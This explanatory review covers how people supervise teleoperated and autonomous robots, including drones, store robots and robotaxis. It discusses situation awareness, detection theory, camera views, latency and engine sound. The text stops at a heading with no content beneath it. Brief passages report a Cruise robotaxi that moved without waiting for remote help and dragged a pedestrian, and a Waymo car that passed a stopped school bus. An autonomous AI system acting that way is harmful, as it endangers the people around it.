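# Human supervision of teleoperated and autonomous robots: what operators notice

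## What does it mean to supervise a robot from a distance?

Supervising a robot remotely means watching, guiding or controlling it from somewhere else, usually through cameras and a screen. The person doing this is called the operator. Remotely supervised robots now include drones, farm and rescue robots, robot arms, humanoids and driverless taxis. Operators cannot touch the robot, and many cannot hear it. They infer its state from cues, which can be sights, sounds or vibrations, and they receive only the cues that the system was built to transmit.

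When hail fell on Beijing in September 2025, emergency software brought driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai to the side of the road. Yu Fei (a pseudonym) watched them stop from her desk, then spent several hours going from car to car on her screens, checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside, Wong reports in *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. On an ordinary day, Yu's colleague Lan Zhi might call a rider about an unfastened seat belt, then look at a closed road where an officer is turning traffic away and send the car guidance to take another route. Neither woman steers, brakes or accelerates, and the car plans and drives the detour itself.

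### Who moves the robot, and who notices trouble first

Yu's job is easy to confuse with remote driving, a form of teleoperation, which means directly controlling a robot's movements from a distance. *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) follows Fernando Flores, a teleoperator who spends up to eight hours a day making mechanical arms pour the same cup of coffee. He controls them through sensors on his hands and arms. After each pour he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot and starts again. His employer, Encord, sells the recorded movements as training data for humanoids. Teleoperation is also used on public roads in Las Vegas, where the company Vay delivers rental cars to customers by remote driving, with no safety driver inside (Nexar, 2026). The service has provided more than 60,000 rides, according to X107.5's *Vay Grows Remote-Driving Rental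 Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas* (2026). A teleoperator both controls the robot and watches for problems, so the same person normally has to notice if the cup is off-centre or a cyclist appears.

Under supervisory control, the robot acts on its own while a person sets goals, watches, and steps in when needed. Workers in Manila do this for robots in the back rooms of Tokyo convenience stores. One operator watches up to 50 machines, according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which draws on reporting by the magazine Rest of World. The robots run by themselves 96 percent of the time, and operators intervene about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, depends heavily on how often operators intervene and for how long. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and recovers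 it with joysticks, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. The same employee can therefore switch between supervisory control and teleoperation many times a day. The robot's software may flag a problem, or the operator may spot one that the software missed.

Remote assistance, Yu's line of work, gives the human a still smaller role. A person answers a vehicle's questions or suggests a path while its software keeps driving. According to AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, the vehicle can request human help when it meets a "trigger", a circumstance beyond what its designers built it to handle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as excluding both the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Under the definitions of SAE (2021), the engineering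 society whose scale of driving automation most of the industry uses, a remote person who drives the car past an obstacle is doing remote driving, while one who sends instructions and lets the car carry out the pass is assisting. SAE rates the car that needs the remote driver one level lower on that scale.

The boundary between remote assistance and teleoperation is less clear in practice. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), that its remote assistants can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which is teleoperation. Terms also vary between sources. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) used "remote assistance" for passenger service and breakdown calls, and "remote management" for advice to the vehicle. A United Nations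 working group on automated driving failed to agree on separate definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and a proposed revision listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats them as synonyms.

Companies stress that the vehicle's computer stays in charge, and some conclude from this that the remote assistant has no responsibility for safety. Koopman rejects that conclusion in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, arguing that an assistant who tells a car whether a light is red, or whether it may pass a stopped school bus, is performing part of the driving task even without touching a control. This seems right as far as perception goes, because a person who misreads a traffic light makes the same perceptual error whether they then send a steering command or click "proceed". Koopman would sort remote workers into six roles (operator,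 supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer), each of which affects safety differently.

### From event to command

Suppose one of the Tokyo robots lets a can slip. The operator in Manila can respond only if eight things happen in order. The slip must leave some trace, a sensor must detect it, a network must carry the signal, and a display must show it. The operator must then look or listen, recognise the fault, decide to act, and get a command back to the robot.

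A remote operator may miss an event because there is little to see, as when a dropped can lands upright on a mat. The camera may also be facing the wrong way, or the robot's own arm may block the view. If the robot has no microphone, the operator cannot hear the can fall. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) lists similar losses for remote drivers, who cannot feel speed, the slope of the road or the weight of the load, cannot hear engine trouble, and may have blind spots between cameras. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) adds network problems, namely delay, lost packets of data and limited bandwidth. Even a good connection usually has some delay, or latency. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the American robotaxi company's median one-way latency as about 150 milliseconds to its centres in the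 United States and 250 to those abroad.

The picture then has to appear on the operator's screen, large enough to show a can, and it may not when the operator has 50 robots to watch. Even if it does, the operator may be looking at another robot, or may see the can and assume a shop worker left it there. An operator who recognises the fault still has to decide whether to step in, and how. Guo Wei, another of the Pony.ai operators Wong interviewed, found narrow-road turns and temporary closures stressful in training because he might select the wrong guidance. Finally, the command travels back over the network to a robot whose surroundings have changed. Some vehicles can refuse the command. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. The office doubts such assurances because a Waymo car passed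 a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

Most of these failures look alike from outside, because the operator did nothing when something went wrong. But they need different remedies. A sharper display won't help if the camera points the wrong way, nor will a new alarm help an operator who saw the can and judged it harmless.

Remote assistance adds a step before human intervention, since the vehicle's software must detect that it needs help before anyone is likely to look. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman describes a Cruise robotaxi that had a pedestrian beneath it and began to move, dragging the person, without waiting for remote help. Even when a request is timely, Koopman adds, the person who receives it needs time to drop the previous task and work out what is going on.

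### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Situation awareness is the technical term for working out what is going on. The standard definition, which the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the case of the dropped can, an operator at level 1 sees a can on the floor. At level 2, the operator understands that the gripper lost it and that the shelf now has a gap. At level 3, the operator foresees that the robot's base will hit the can on its next pass.

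Most situation awareness errors may be failures of perception. In aviation, the share was about 76 percent, according to figures from Jones and Endsley in *Cognitive States Matter*, and the causes included distraction, narrowed attention, high workload and unclear displays. But pilots in a cockpit can feel and hear their aircraft, so the share could well be different for remote operators.

Some critics regard situation awareness as little more than a label for several mental processes at once, but researchers have developed many tools to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools.

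The best-supported method is the freeze test, known as SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique). The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks participants what is where, what it means and what will happen next. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight simulator stopped at six points and participants answered 38 questions on paper, turned away from the instruments. Moens and colleagues report that across 152 studies in which researchers expected a difference in awareness between conditions, the freeze test found one in 85.5 percent, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that applied the method as its designers intended. The test can't be used on public roads, because traffic can't be stopped and hidden in the same way. It also depends on participants' memory of the display. Linkov and Vanžura cite an experiment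 in which experienced drivers outscored novices when the screen went black, but the gap disappeared when the last image stayed up.

Researchers who cannot stop the task can ask questions while it runs and record how quickly and accurately the operator answers. This is more practical than stopping the task, but weaker. The best-known version detected the expected difference in only 64 percent of studies. Operators can look up the answer on the display or put the question off until a calm moment, so a slow reply may only mean that they were busy. Reaction time to the fault itself is closer to what an employer cares about, but a fault that nobody noticed has no reaction time. The average reaction time can therefore be short even when the operator misses half of the faults.

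Eye tracking suits desk work because it runs continuously without interrupting the operator. It records where the eyes point, so it bears only on level 1, and even there a person can look straight at an object without registering it. Moens and colleagues note that four of ten studies comparing eye movements with freeze-test scores found a significant correlation. Gaze measures also change with workload and emotion.

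Asking operators to rate their own awareness is the easiest way to measure it, but the least trustworthy. Most studies find no significant correlation between these ratings and freeze-test scores, and the ratings seem to reflect the operators' confidence instead. Linkov and Vanžura, drawing on Endsley, point out that an operator with low awareness and high confidence is probably the worst person to have at the desk.

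Self-report is more reliable for measuring how hard the work felt. Researchers usually measure workload, the mental demand of a task, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, sometimes after weighting each by how much the operator says it mattered. Because the operator gives the ratings at the end, the score can't show when the workload was high. Two hours of boredom and five frantic minutes may produce a score that suggests a comfortable workload. A low score also doesn't mean that the operator noticed any problems.

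### Separating a good eye from a low threshold

An experimenter can test whether operators catch faults by showing them video clips of a robot at work, some of which contain a fault. For example, an operator might watch 200 clips, 20 of them with a fault. The operator reports a fault in 15 of those 20 (hits), overlooks the other 5 (misses), and also reports one in 18 of the 180 normal clips (false alarms). The hit rate is 15/20, or 0.75, and the false-alarm rate is 18/180, or 0.10.

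Signal detection theory turns these two rates into two separate facts about the operator. It assumes that every clip produces some impression of wrongness, that faulty clips produce more of it on average, and that the two kinds overlap because some normal clips look odd and some faults look mild. The operator reports a fault whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two overlapping bell curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

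d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.67 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.96

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.67 − 1.28) ≈ 0.30

The results come from unrounded values. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell faults from normal running. A positive c means the operator needs more evidence than an unbiased operator would before reporting a fault.

If the same operator, with the same eyesight and screen, becomes more cautious about raising false alarms, hits fall to 12 and false alarms to 8. The hit rate is worse, but only c has changed. The 0.01 drop in d′ comes from rounding the counts to whole numbers.

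| Operator | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) | d′ | c | Clips judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 18 | 1.96 | 0.30 | 88.5% |
| More cautious about reporting | 12 | 8 | 1.95 | 0.72 | 92% |
| Quicker to report | 18 | 45 | 1.96 | −0.30 | 76.5% |
| Original, with a clearer display | 18 | 18 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 90% |

The last column shows why accuracy is a poor guide. An operator who reported no faults in any of the 200 clips would score 90 percent, higher than the original operator, who caught three-quarters of the faults. The hit rate is also misleading. The operator who is more willing to report faults and the one with the clearer display both catch 18, but only the display makes faults easier to see. If an experiment reports more detections but omits false alarms, readers cannot tell which of these two changes produced the increase.

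Such figures are imprecise when they are based on few faults. With 20 faults, a measured d′ of 1.96 is compatible with a true value from about 1.3 to 2.6, so a single operator's gain from a new display could easily be luck. Faults are also rarer on real shifts than one in ten clips. If one clip in a thousand held a fault, the original operator would raise about 100 false alarms for each fault in the stream, and would soon have good reason to require more evidence before reporting. That would raise c and lower the hit rate without reducing sensitivity, which is one possible explanation for the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on.

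## What do a robot's cameras show, and what do they hide?

How well an operator can tell a fault from normal running depends first on the picture. Compared with standing beside the robot, remote video gives a narrower field of view, at lower resolution and with fewer images per second. It also arrives late, usually lacks depth, and shows the scene only from where the camera is mounted. These limits impair different judgements. For example, an operator may be able to read the label on a can but not tell whether the gripper has reached it.

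### Field of view and resolution

Field of view is the angle a camera covers. In *SPOT*, Fang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and wide views with ten operators, seven of them new to teleoperation, who controlled a humanoid through a virtual-reality headset. With a 110-degree window that they could turn by moving their heads, operators took an average of 0.96 seconds to find an object that appeared off to one side. With a wide fisheye view, they took 0.11 seconds. When the robot dropped something while walking, operators needed 20.3 seconds to recover it with the narrow view and 11.1 with the wide one. The wide view was also steadier, so these differences can't all be attributed to width. But when the researchers narrowed the wide view and changed nothing else, the time to fetch two objects, one on each side of the robot, rose from 9.8 to 14.1 seconds.

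A wider lens spreads the same number of pixels over a larger angle. A drinks can 6.6 centimetres wide spans about 0.76 degrees from five metres away. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the can is about 24 pixels across if the image covers 60 degrees, and about 8 if it covers 180. It is smaller still when the picture shares a screen with pictures from other robots. At that size an operator could probably see that something is on the floor, but not whether it is dented or leaking.

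Wide views also change how far away things look. *Impact of camera height and field-of-view on distance judgement and gap selection* (2025) tested cameras that replace car mirrors and found that wider views made distance estimates more accurate overall. But wider views also led people to make more of the dangerous overestimates of distance and to accept smaller gaps in traffic. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the wide view and miss this risk. Narrow views led people to underestimate distance and drive too cautiously. Camera height had no significant effect.

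Compression removes further detail. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that mobile 4G links average 3 to 8 megabits per second, so software has to discard part of the picture before sending it. The paper also summarises a 2022 experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues made remote drivers' video steadily coarser. Drivers first noticed the loss at compression level 36, but their reactions became significantly slower only at levels 44 and 50. Complaints about picture quality may therefore be a useful early warning of slower reactions.

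### Frame rate and the judgement of speed

In *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, Chen and Thropp (2007) reviewed more than 50 studies and found strong support for what is still the standard threshold, around 15 images per second, for both perception and control tasks. For many tasks, performance at around 10 was worse but acceptable. The recent driving experiments don't test this threshold because they hold the frame rate constant at a higher value (20 per second in the simulator that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used).

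At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves 0.9 metres between camera images at 15 frames per second and 1.4 metres at 10. A low frame rate therefore matters most when an operator is judging movement, such as whether a cyclist is pulling out, and much less when the operator is checking whether a parked robot is holding a cup.

Speed is hard to judge from video even when the motion is smooth. People mostly underestimate it, especially at low speeds. The width of the picture strongly affects their estimates, because nearby objects appear to move fastest at its edges. Training improves speed judgements, at least for a while. A speed readout is simpler, but the operator has to look at it.

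### How far a car travels before the operator can act

Latency is the time video takes to reach the operator plus the time a command takes to move the robot. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed both on a research car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's, and a small light in front of the car's camera. Over a commercial 5G network, the light took an average of 193 milliseconds to appear on the operator's screen, and a turn of the operator's wheel took 306 milliseconds to turn the car's, for a total of 499 milliseconds.

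Suppose a child steps into the road in front of this car at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. Darvish and colleagues put human reaction time to something seen at 250 to 300 milliseconds. Taking the faster figure:

distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

distance = 13.9 × (0.193 + 0.25 + 0.306) ≈ 10.4 metres

The car covers 2.7 metres before the child appears on the screen, 3.5 metres during the operator's quarter-second reaction, and just over 4 metres before the wheels begin to turn. A driver in the car needs reaction time too, so operating remotely adds about 7 metres. A quarter of a second is also optimistic for a busy street. If the operator needs a full second to recognise the child and choose what to do, the total is nearly 21 metres. At 10 miles per hour, the limit Tesla gives for its remote assistants, the car would travel 3.3 metres in total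 with the quarter-second reaction. These distances assume that the brakes respond as slowly as the steering did, but Provost and colleagues measured only steering, with the car parked.

A better network would barely shorten these delays, because the network accounted for only about 25 of the 499 milliseconds. Provost and colleagues attribute roughly 120 to the camera and 270 to the machinery that turns the wheels. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test from the same laboratory, with a similar video delay of 202 milliseconds and a network round trip of only 47.

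It is less clear how much delay a remote driver can tolerate. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports that remote driving systems typically aim for a total delay of 100 to 150 milliseconds, partly because late video makes distance harder to judge. Experiments suggest that this target is cautious. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025), 29 students drove a simulated city route, and crashes, navigation errors and workload were not significantly worse with a delay of 150 milliseconds than with 50. In a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly worsen driving either. At 300 milliseconds, driving was clearly worse in difficult manoeuvres such as steering between pylons, but often tolerable in simple or slow ones.

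Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, also put the limit at 300 milliseconds. Twenty drivers made 700 simulated runs through a double lane change, with delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. But in the pairwise tests, path error differed significantly from the no-delay condition only at 500 milliseconds, where it was about 60 percent higher, and at 900, where it was almost four times as high. The result at 400 milliseconds is ambiguous. Drivers also finished faster at 900 milliseconds than with no delay, so completion time alone would be a misleading measure of their performance. Lim and colleagues interpret the faster times as drivers putting arrival ahead of safety.

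Drivers can experience a much longer delay than researchers add. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used a simulator that already took 413 milliseconds to show the result of a steering command, so the total delay in their "300 ms" condition was about 700 milliseconds. Among 25 drivers, the longer delay produced more steering corrections. Crashes were 2.3 times as frequent with 300 milliseconds added as with 100, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the true effect could be anything from a modest fall to a sevenfold rise. Heart rate rose by about 12 beats per minute, which the researchers take as a sign of strain, but they also report longer intervals between heartbeats, which contradicts a faster heart rate.

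Delay probably becomes clearly harmful somewhere between 300 and 500 milliseconds, and sooner in tight spaces. This range is uncertain because other simulators may have hidden delays of their own. Cauchi and colleagues note that a steady delay is easier to handle than a changing one, so an average can make a connection look better than it is.

One remedy is a predictive display, which draws the vehicle where it should be now instead of where the delayed video shows it. In an experiment by Brudnak, a half-second delay increased path deviation by 148 percent, and a predictive display then cut the deviation by 35 percent. The students driving with a 150-millisecond delay got no benefit from a predictive display, probably because the delay did them little harm. But Prakash and colleagues found better path-keeping with one at delays of 70 to 150 milliseconds, on a slow course with corners and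 lane changes. These displays help operators steer more than they help them notice things. The students' display predicted only the position of their own car, so a child who had just stepped into the road would not yet appear.

### Depth, slope and contact

Operators viewing a scene through a single-lens camera can still judge distance from size, shadows, movement and which object hides another, but they lose the depth cue that comes from the difference between their two eyes' views. Showing the picture in a headset doesn't restore that cue. *Distance Estimation in a Telepresence Scenario* examines this combination of a headset and a single-lens camera.

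Stereo video sends a separate image to each eye. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the operator's display for their humanoid robot and kept everything else, the time to fetch two objects rose by 43 percent, and the time to walk to a light switch and press it rose by 27 percent. Operators had trouble judging how far the gripper was from its target and needed several tries. These tasks were within arm's reach, where the two eyes' views differ most. Stereo would be much less help to a remote driver judging a gap 50 metres ahead.

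A second camera can supply some of the missing depth. A gripper that stops five centimetres short of a can may look from behind as if it has reached it, but the gap is visible from the side. Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used this arrangement for a remote arm, with one view inset in the other so that operators could compare them without switching.

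Slopes can be hard to see on camera because the camera tilts with the robot. On a steady incline, the ground can stay in the same part of the image, and the slope may look level if there are no buildings or horizon behind it. None of the experiments here measured how steep a slope has to be before operators notice it.

Contact is even harder to judge from video, which shows that a gripper is around a cup but often not whether it is squeezing the cup or just touching it. Darvish and colleagues consider vision insufficient for many jobs that involve large forces. They add that people react to touch in 100 to 150 milliseconds, about twice as fast as to something they see, so an operator relying on video also learns of a collision later than one who can feel it.

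### Views from the head, the hand and the room

Operators of humanoid robots usually look through cameras in the robot's head or watch the robot from outside. Fang and colleagues compared an outside view with two stereo head views, one narrow and the other wide and stabilised. Each operator did each task 20 times with each view.

| Measure (Fang and colleagues) | Outside view | Narrow head view | Wide, stabilised head view |
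|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recover a dropped object | 15.1 s | 20.3 s | 11.1 s |
| Success in the drop task | 79.5% | 96.5% | 98% |
| Grasp attempts when fetching two objects | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Success in pressing a light switch | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Comfort, out of 5 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

With the outside view, operators could always see the whole scene, so they spent no time searching for objects off to one side. This makes an outside camera good for noticing, for example, that a can has fallen. But operators were worse at picking things up with this view, particularly when using the arm further from the camera. The light switch was almost impossible to use, and no novice succeeded, because the robot had to turn around to reach it and operators then lost track of how it was standing.

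*One Body, Two Minds* (2026) reports more favourable results for the outside view. In each of 24 pairs, one person used a headset to operate extra robotic limbs in the other's space. The outside view made navigation more efficient and reduced errors, while a steady first-person view suited fine adjustments of the hands. These operators could switch views as the task changed, whereas Fang's operators had to keep the same view throughout each trial, which may explain most of the disagreement.

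Darvish and colleagues report that headset users often get motion sickness. Human eyes compensate for head movement automatically, but a walking robot's camera shakes the whole picture. Fang and colleagues corrected for the camera's rotation before displaying the image. Removing this correction raised the time for the light-switch task from 11.5 to 18.4 seconds, a larger increase than removing stereo or the wide view caused, but added less than a second to the task of fetching two objects. The comfort ratings come from ten people doing one short task, so they can't show how an operator would feel after eight hours.

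Virtual reality can also replace the video with a model. In *PUPPET*, Vats, Groshev and colleagues (2026) built a virtual copy of a laboratory and used motion-tracking cameras to keep it matched to the real robot and objects. Thirty people used the robot to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf. After a first trial to learn the task, they averaged 68.7 seconds in virtual reality, 95.0 seconds with three camera feeds on a monitor, and 72.1 seconds standing in the room.

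The headset may not account for the whole 26-second gain over the monitor, because people in virtual reality moved the robot's arm with their own hands, while those at the monitor used a keyboard. The comparison between the monitor and the room is cleaner, because both groups of trials used the same keyboard and joystick. People took about 23 seconds longer, or roughly a third more time, when they worked through three camera feeds instead of being in the room.

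A virtual copy can hide faults from the operator. Vats and colleagues tracked the robot and the task objects with markers. A spill, a loose cable or a broken piece of the cylinder would carry no marker, so it would presumably be missing from the copy. The operator would see a clear, stable, three-dimensional picture of a laboratory with nothing wrong. Showing live video alongside the model would reduce that risk.

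### Who should aim the camera?

Someone has to aim each added camera and decide when to look through it. Aiming it with a joystick takes attention away from the robot. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (Lotfy, Mahmoudi and Veas, 2026), 17 people guided a four-legged robot through a maze and photographed symbols on the walls. When the camera followed their head movements, they finished faster, switched between cameras less often and reported lower workload than when they aimed it with a joystick. The robot also had less contact with the walls.

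A supervisor could hand the job to software instead. *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, by Valiton, Baez and colleagues, tested whether this helps people detect errors. Fourteen participants, mostly engineering students, watched a humanoid nursing robot tidy a workspace by itself. It had to pick up five cups in alphabetical order, stacking some and putting the others in a bin. The researchers planted 11 to 15 errors in each trial. Some were precision errors, where the gripper was misaligned with a cup, or a cup with the stack or bin. In others, the robot took the wrong cup or was about to put a cup in the wrong place.

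Participants had two views, one at a time. A fixed 180-degree camera on the robot's head showed the whole workspace, and a movable camera on the idle hand gave a closer look at the working one. Everyone tried three arrangements in varying order:

- In manual control, the participant aimed the hand camera and chose which view to watch.
- In partly automatic control, software aimed the hand camera and the participant chose the view.
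- In fully automatic control, software did both.

Before each pick, stack or drop into the bin, the robot's software prompted the participant to judge whether the action was correct. The participant answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. At the same time, they answered spoken arithmetic questions, which gave the researchers a measure of workload in addition to the NASA-TLX.

People made decisions faster with both automatic aiming arrangements than under manual control, but not significantly more accurately. Speed did not differ significantly between the two automatic arrangements. Median mental demand and effort both fell from 4 to 3, and physical demand fell from 2 to 1. Experienced video-game players decided faster than the others under manual control, but automatic aiming removed that advantage. Gaming experience and gender overlapped too closely in this group to separate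 their effects.

Letting software choose the view as well did not increase speed further, and participants were significantly less confident than in either other arrangement. Median confidence was 5 in all three, so the drop came from a minority of answers. Trust in the camera software also fell after people used it. The software sometimes chose a poor view, and participants could not switch to another. Ten of the 14 preferred the partly automatic arrangement. Valiton and colleagues conclude that automatic selection reduced awareness of the task, but they base this on the lower confidence, and accuracy did not fall significantly.

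The accuracy result has other limitations. With 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also report accuracy as a single figure, which doesn't separate sensitivity to errors from readiness to report them. Most importantly, the robot waited for an answer before every action, so a bad view could lengthen a participant's decision time instead of causing a miss. When a robot doesn't wait, the operator can't take that extra time, and a slow or badly aimed camera could make them miss the error.

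Participants mostly used the hand camera to check grasps and stacking. They said they preferred the head camera for large movements and sequence errors, but what they watched varied widely and often did not match their stated preference. *Warping the Workspace* (2026) found a similar mismatch in humanoid teleoperation, where the view with the most completed trials did not get the most votes. Operators' stated preferences are therefore a weak basis for choosing a default camera.

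An extra view is most useful when it shows something the main view can't, such as whether the gripper is lined up with the cup. It takes attention when the operator has to aim the camera, remember what the other one showed, or work out how the two views fit together. Some of Valiton's participants switched back and forth several times to resolve a single error. Showing both views side by side would have removed the need to switch, but it might have distracted them more. Valiton and colleagues recommend two or three cameras, with software to aim the movable ones and an easy way for the operator to override any automatic switch.

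## Does hearing the robot help its operator?

A microphone, unlike a camera, picks up events from all around a robot, and operators hear them whichever way they are facing. Experiments with simulated drones give reasonable evidence that engine sound helps people notice engine faults. The claim that sound helps with other faults and other robots still rests mostly on argument rather than experiments.

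### What machine sound carries

Machine sound is the noise a robot makes as it works, including noise from motors, engines and contact with objects. The pitch of a motor or engine usually follows its speed. A motor under strain slows and may growl, wheels that lose their grip spin faster without the vehicle speeding up, and a gripper that touches something makes a knock or a scrape. In *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Williams (2008) notes that pilots learn their aircraft's normal noises through experience and treat a change as a clue that something is wrong.

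Hearing matters most when the eyes are busy, because sharp vision covers only about one degree. Williams cites an experiment in which people looking straight at an airliner five miles away were certain to detect it, but the probability fell below 20 percent when its image was 10 degrees off centre. On a monitor 60 centimetres away, 10 degrees is about 11 centimetres, so an operator could easily miss a small change in the next window. But listening to a voice read out an altitude takes much longer than glancing at a number, and two sounds at once interfere with each other.

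Most drone control stations do not carry sound from the aircraft. Williams found in 2008 that manufacturers had done little to replace the cues that remote pilots lose, and *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019) still describes live sound as unusual for pilots who fly by camera. This may be partly because operators can fly without sound, which makes a microphone and an audio channel easy to leave out. A microphone beside a propeller also picks up a lot of wind noise.

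### What a drone pilot loses by leaving the cockpit

Williams listed the cues that reveal each of several faults to a pilot on board, then used a questionnaire to find out which of these cues drone pilots had. The table counts the entries in those lists.

| Fault | Cues in a cockpit | Cues at a drone station | Machine sounds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 6 | 2 | Engine noise |
| Icing | 6 | 1 | Engine noise, air flowing over the aircraft |
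| Stall (the wings lose lift) | 6 | 2 | Air flowing over the aircraft |
| Turbulence | 4 | 2 | None listed |
| Unusual attitude (a dangerous tilt) | 4 | 1 | None listed |

These counts are crude because they give a faint vibration the same weight as a loud bang, and some drones have cameras that restore part of the view. Which cues disappear is more important. Most of them, like vibration and engine noise, reach pilots wherever they are looking. The remaining cues are mostly numbers on a screen, which help only if the pilot is looking at them.

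Some engine faults aren't loud, even in a cockpit. Williams reproduces an FAA list of jet engine malfunctions in which seven types accounted for 54 of 79 accidents and incidents. Most of the seven start with a bang, but the main sign of one, a loss of power on approach to landing, is a drop in the instrument readings.

The crash of a Predator B drone in Arizona in April 2006 shows how the loss of these cues can mislead a pilot. The pilot accidentally shut off the engine while transferring control from one station to another. The camera view showed the nose dip briefly, and the pilot, who was experienced in ordinary aircraft, took this for a lost data link. In a cockpit, the engine noise would have changed and the pilot would have felt the aircraft move. The station sounded an alarm, but it used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought that a satellite connection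 had dropped.

The number of accidents that sound would have prevented is hard to estimate. Williams judged that missing sensory information contributed to 3 percent of accidents with the Pioneer, a military drone, and to 17 to 19 percent with three others (the Shadow, Hunter and Predator). Those figures cover every lost sense, including balance and touch, and many of the accident reports lacked enough detail for a firm judgement. They suggest that missing sensory information is a real problem, but they don't show that giving operators sound would solve it.

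### Sound helped with engine failures but not with heading failures

The FAA's second study, *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012), tested sound directly. Its 32 participants were 16 pilots and 16 people who had never flown. Each supervised one simulated drone for about 40 minutes. For half of them, the only warning was a number on the screen turning red. The other half also heard simulated engine noise throughout and a beeping alarm whenever a number turned red. Within each group, half entered new headings and altitudes themselves, while the other half let the drone follow its route automatically.

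Williams introduced four failures during each flight, some of the engine and some of the heading control. Participants had to press a recovery button for the failed system. Without sound, 25 percent of them failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds. With sound, everyone responded in time. Williams scored responses against this limit and gives no average reaction times, so the result doesn't show how many seconds sound saves.

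The evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest, because 25% of 16 people is only four people. Williams reports a p-value of 0.033 from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with counts this small. An exact test on the same numbers gives about 0.10. The direction of the effect is plausible, but four people provide little evidence for decisions about control station design.

Sound gave no benefit for heading failures, most likely because an engine failure changes the engine noise and a heading failure doesn't. The simulated aircraft was a Cessna 172, a small plane whose two-blade propeller produces an 80-hertz tone at a typical 2,400 revolutions per minute. The warning came on at 2,000, where the tone would be 67 hertz, about three semitones lower. If the simulated noise was realistic, attentive listeners could have heard the pitch fall before any alarm. A drone that drifts 10 degrees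 off its heading sounds the same as one flying straight, so the beep was the only sound that could help operators notice the drift.

That beep was the same for both failures, but participants responded better to only one of them, which is some reason to credit the engine noise. This evidence isn't conclusive, because participants probably watched the heading more closely than the engine, and those in the manual group had to change the heading themselves. Williams accepts that the experiment can't separate the effects of the alarm and the engine noise.

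Sound may even have delayed some responses. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed the heading button before the warning appeared because they had seen the drone drifting. None of the eight with sound pressed it early, although a difference of three pilots could easily be chance. Some participants noticed the drift but moved the cursor over the button and waited for the warning, as an operator who expects an alarm has reason to do. They had perceived the fault, so their response criterion had changed rather than their sensitivity.

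Participants generally rated the control station as less complex with sound, even though the sound gave them more to attend to. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Lower complexity ratings are poor evidence that operators will catch more faults.

The evidence for live sound is more mixed. In the 2019 study, 18 people trained to fly a drone and completed six navigation tasks and twelve spotting tasks. The researchers compared flying by direct sight, by monitor and by video goggles, with and without sound and with and without wind. Sound improved some aspects of performance and worsened others. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* suggests that sound helps when the picture lacks detail and distracts when the picture is good enough. That seems sensible, but the tasks measured timing and accuracy in flight, so they provide little evidence about whether sound reveals a failing motor.

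### Recreating a motor sound for a robot in space

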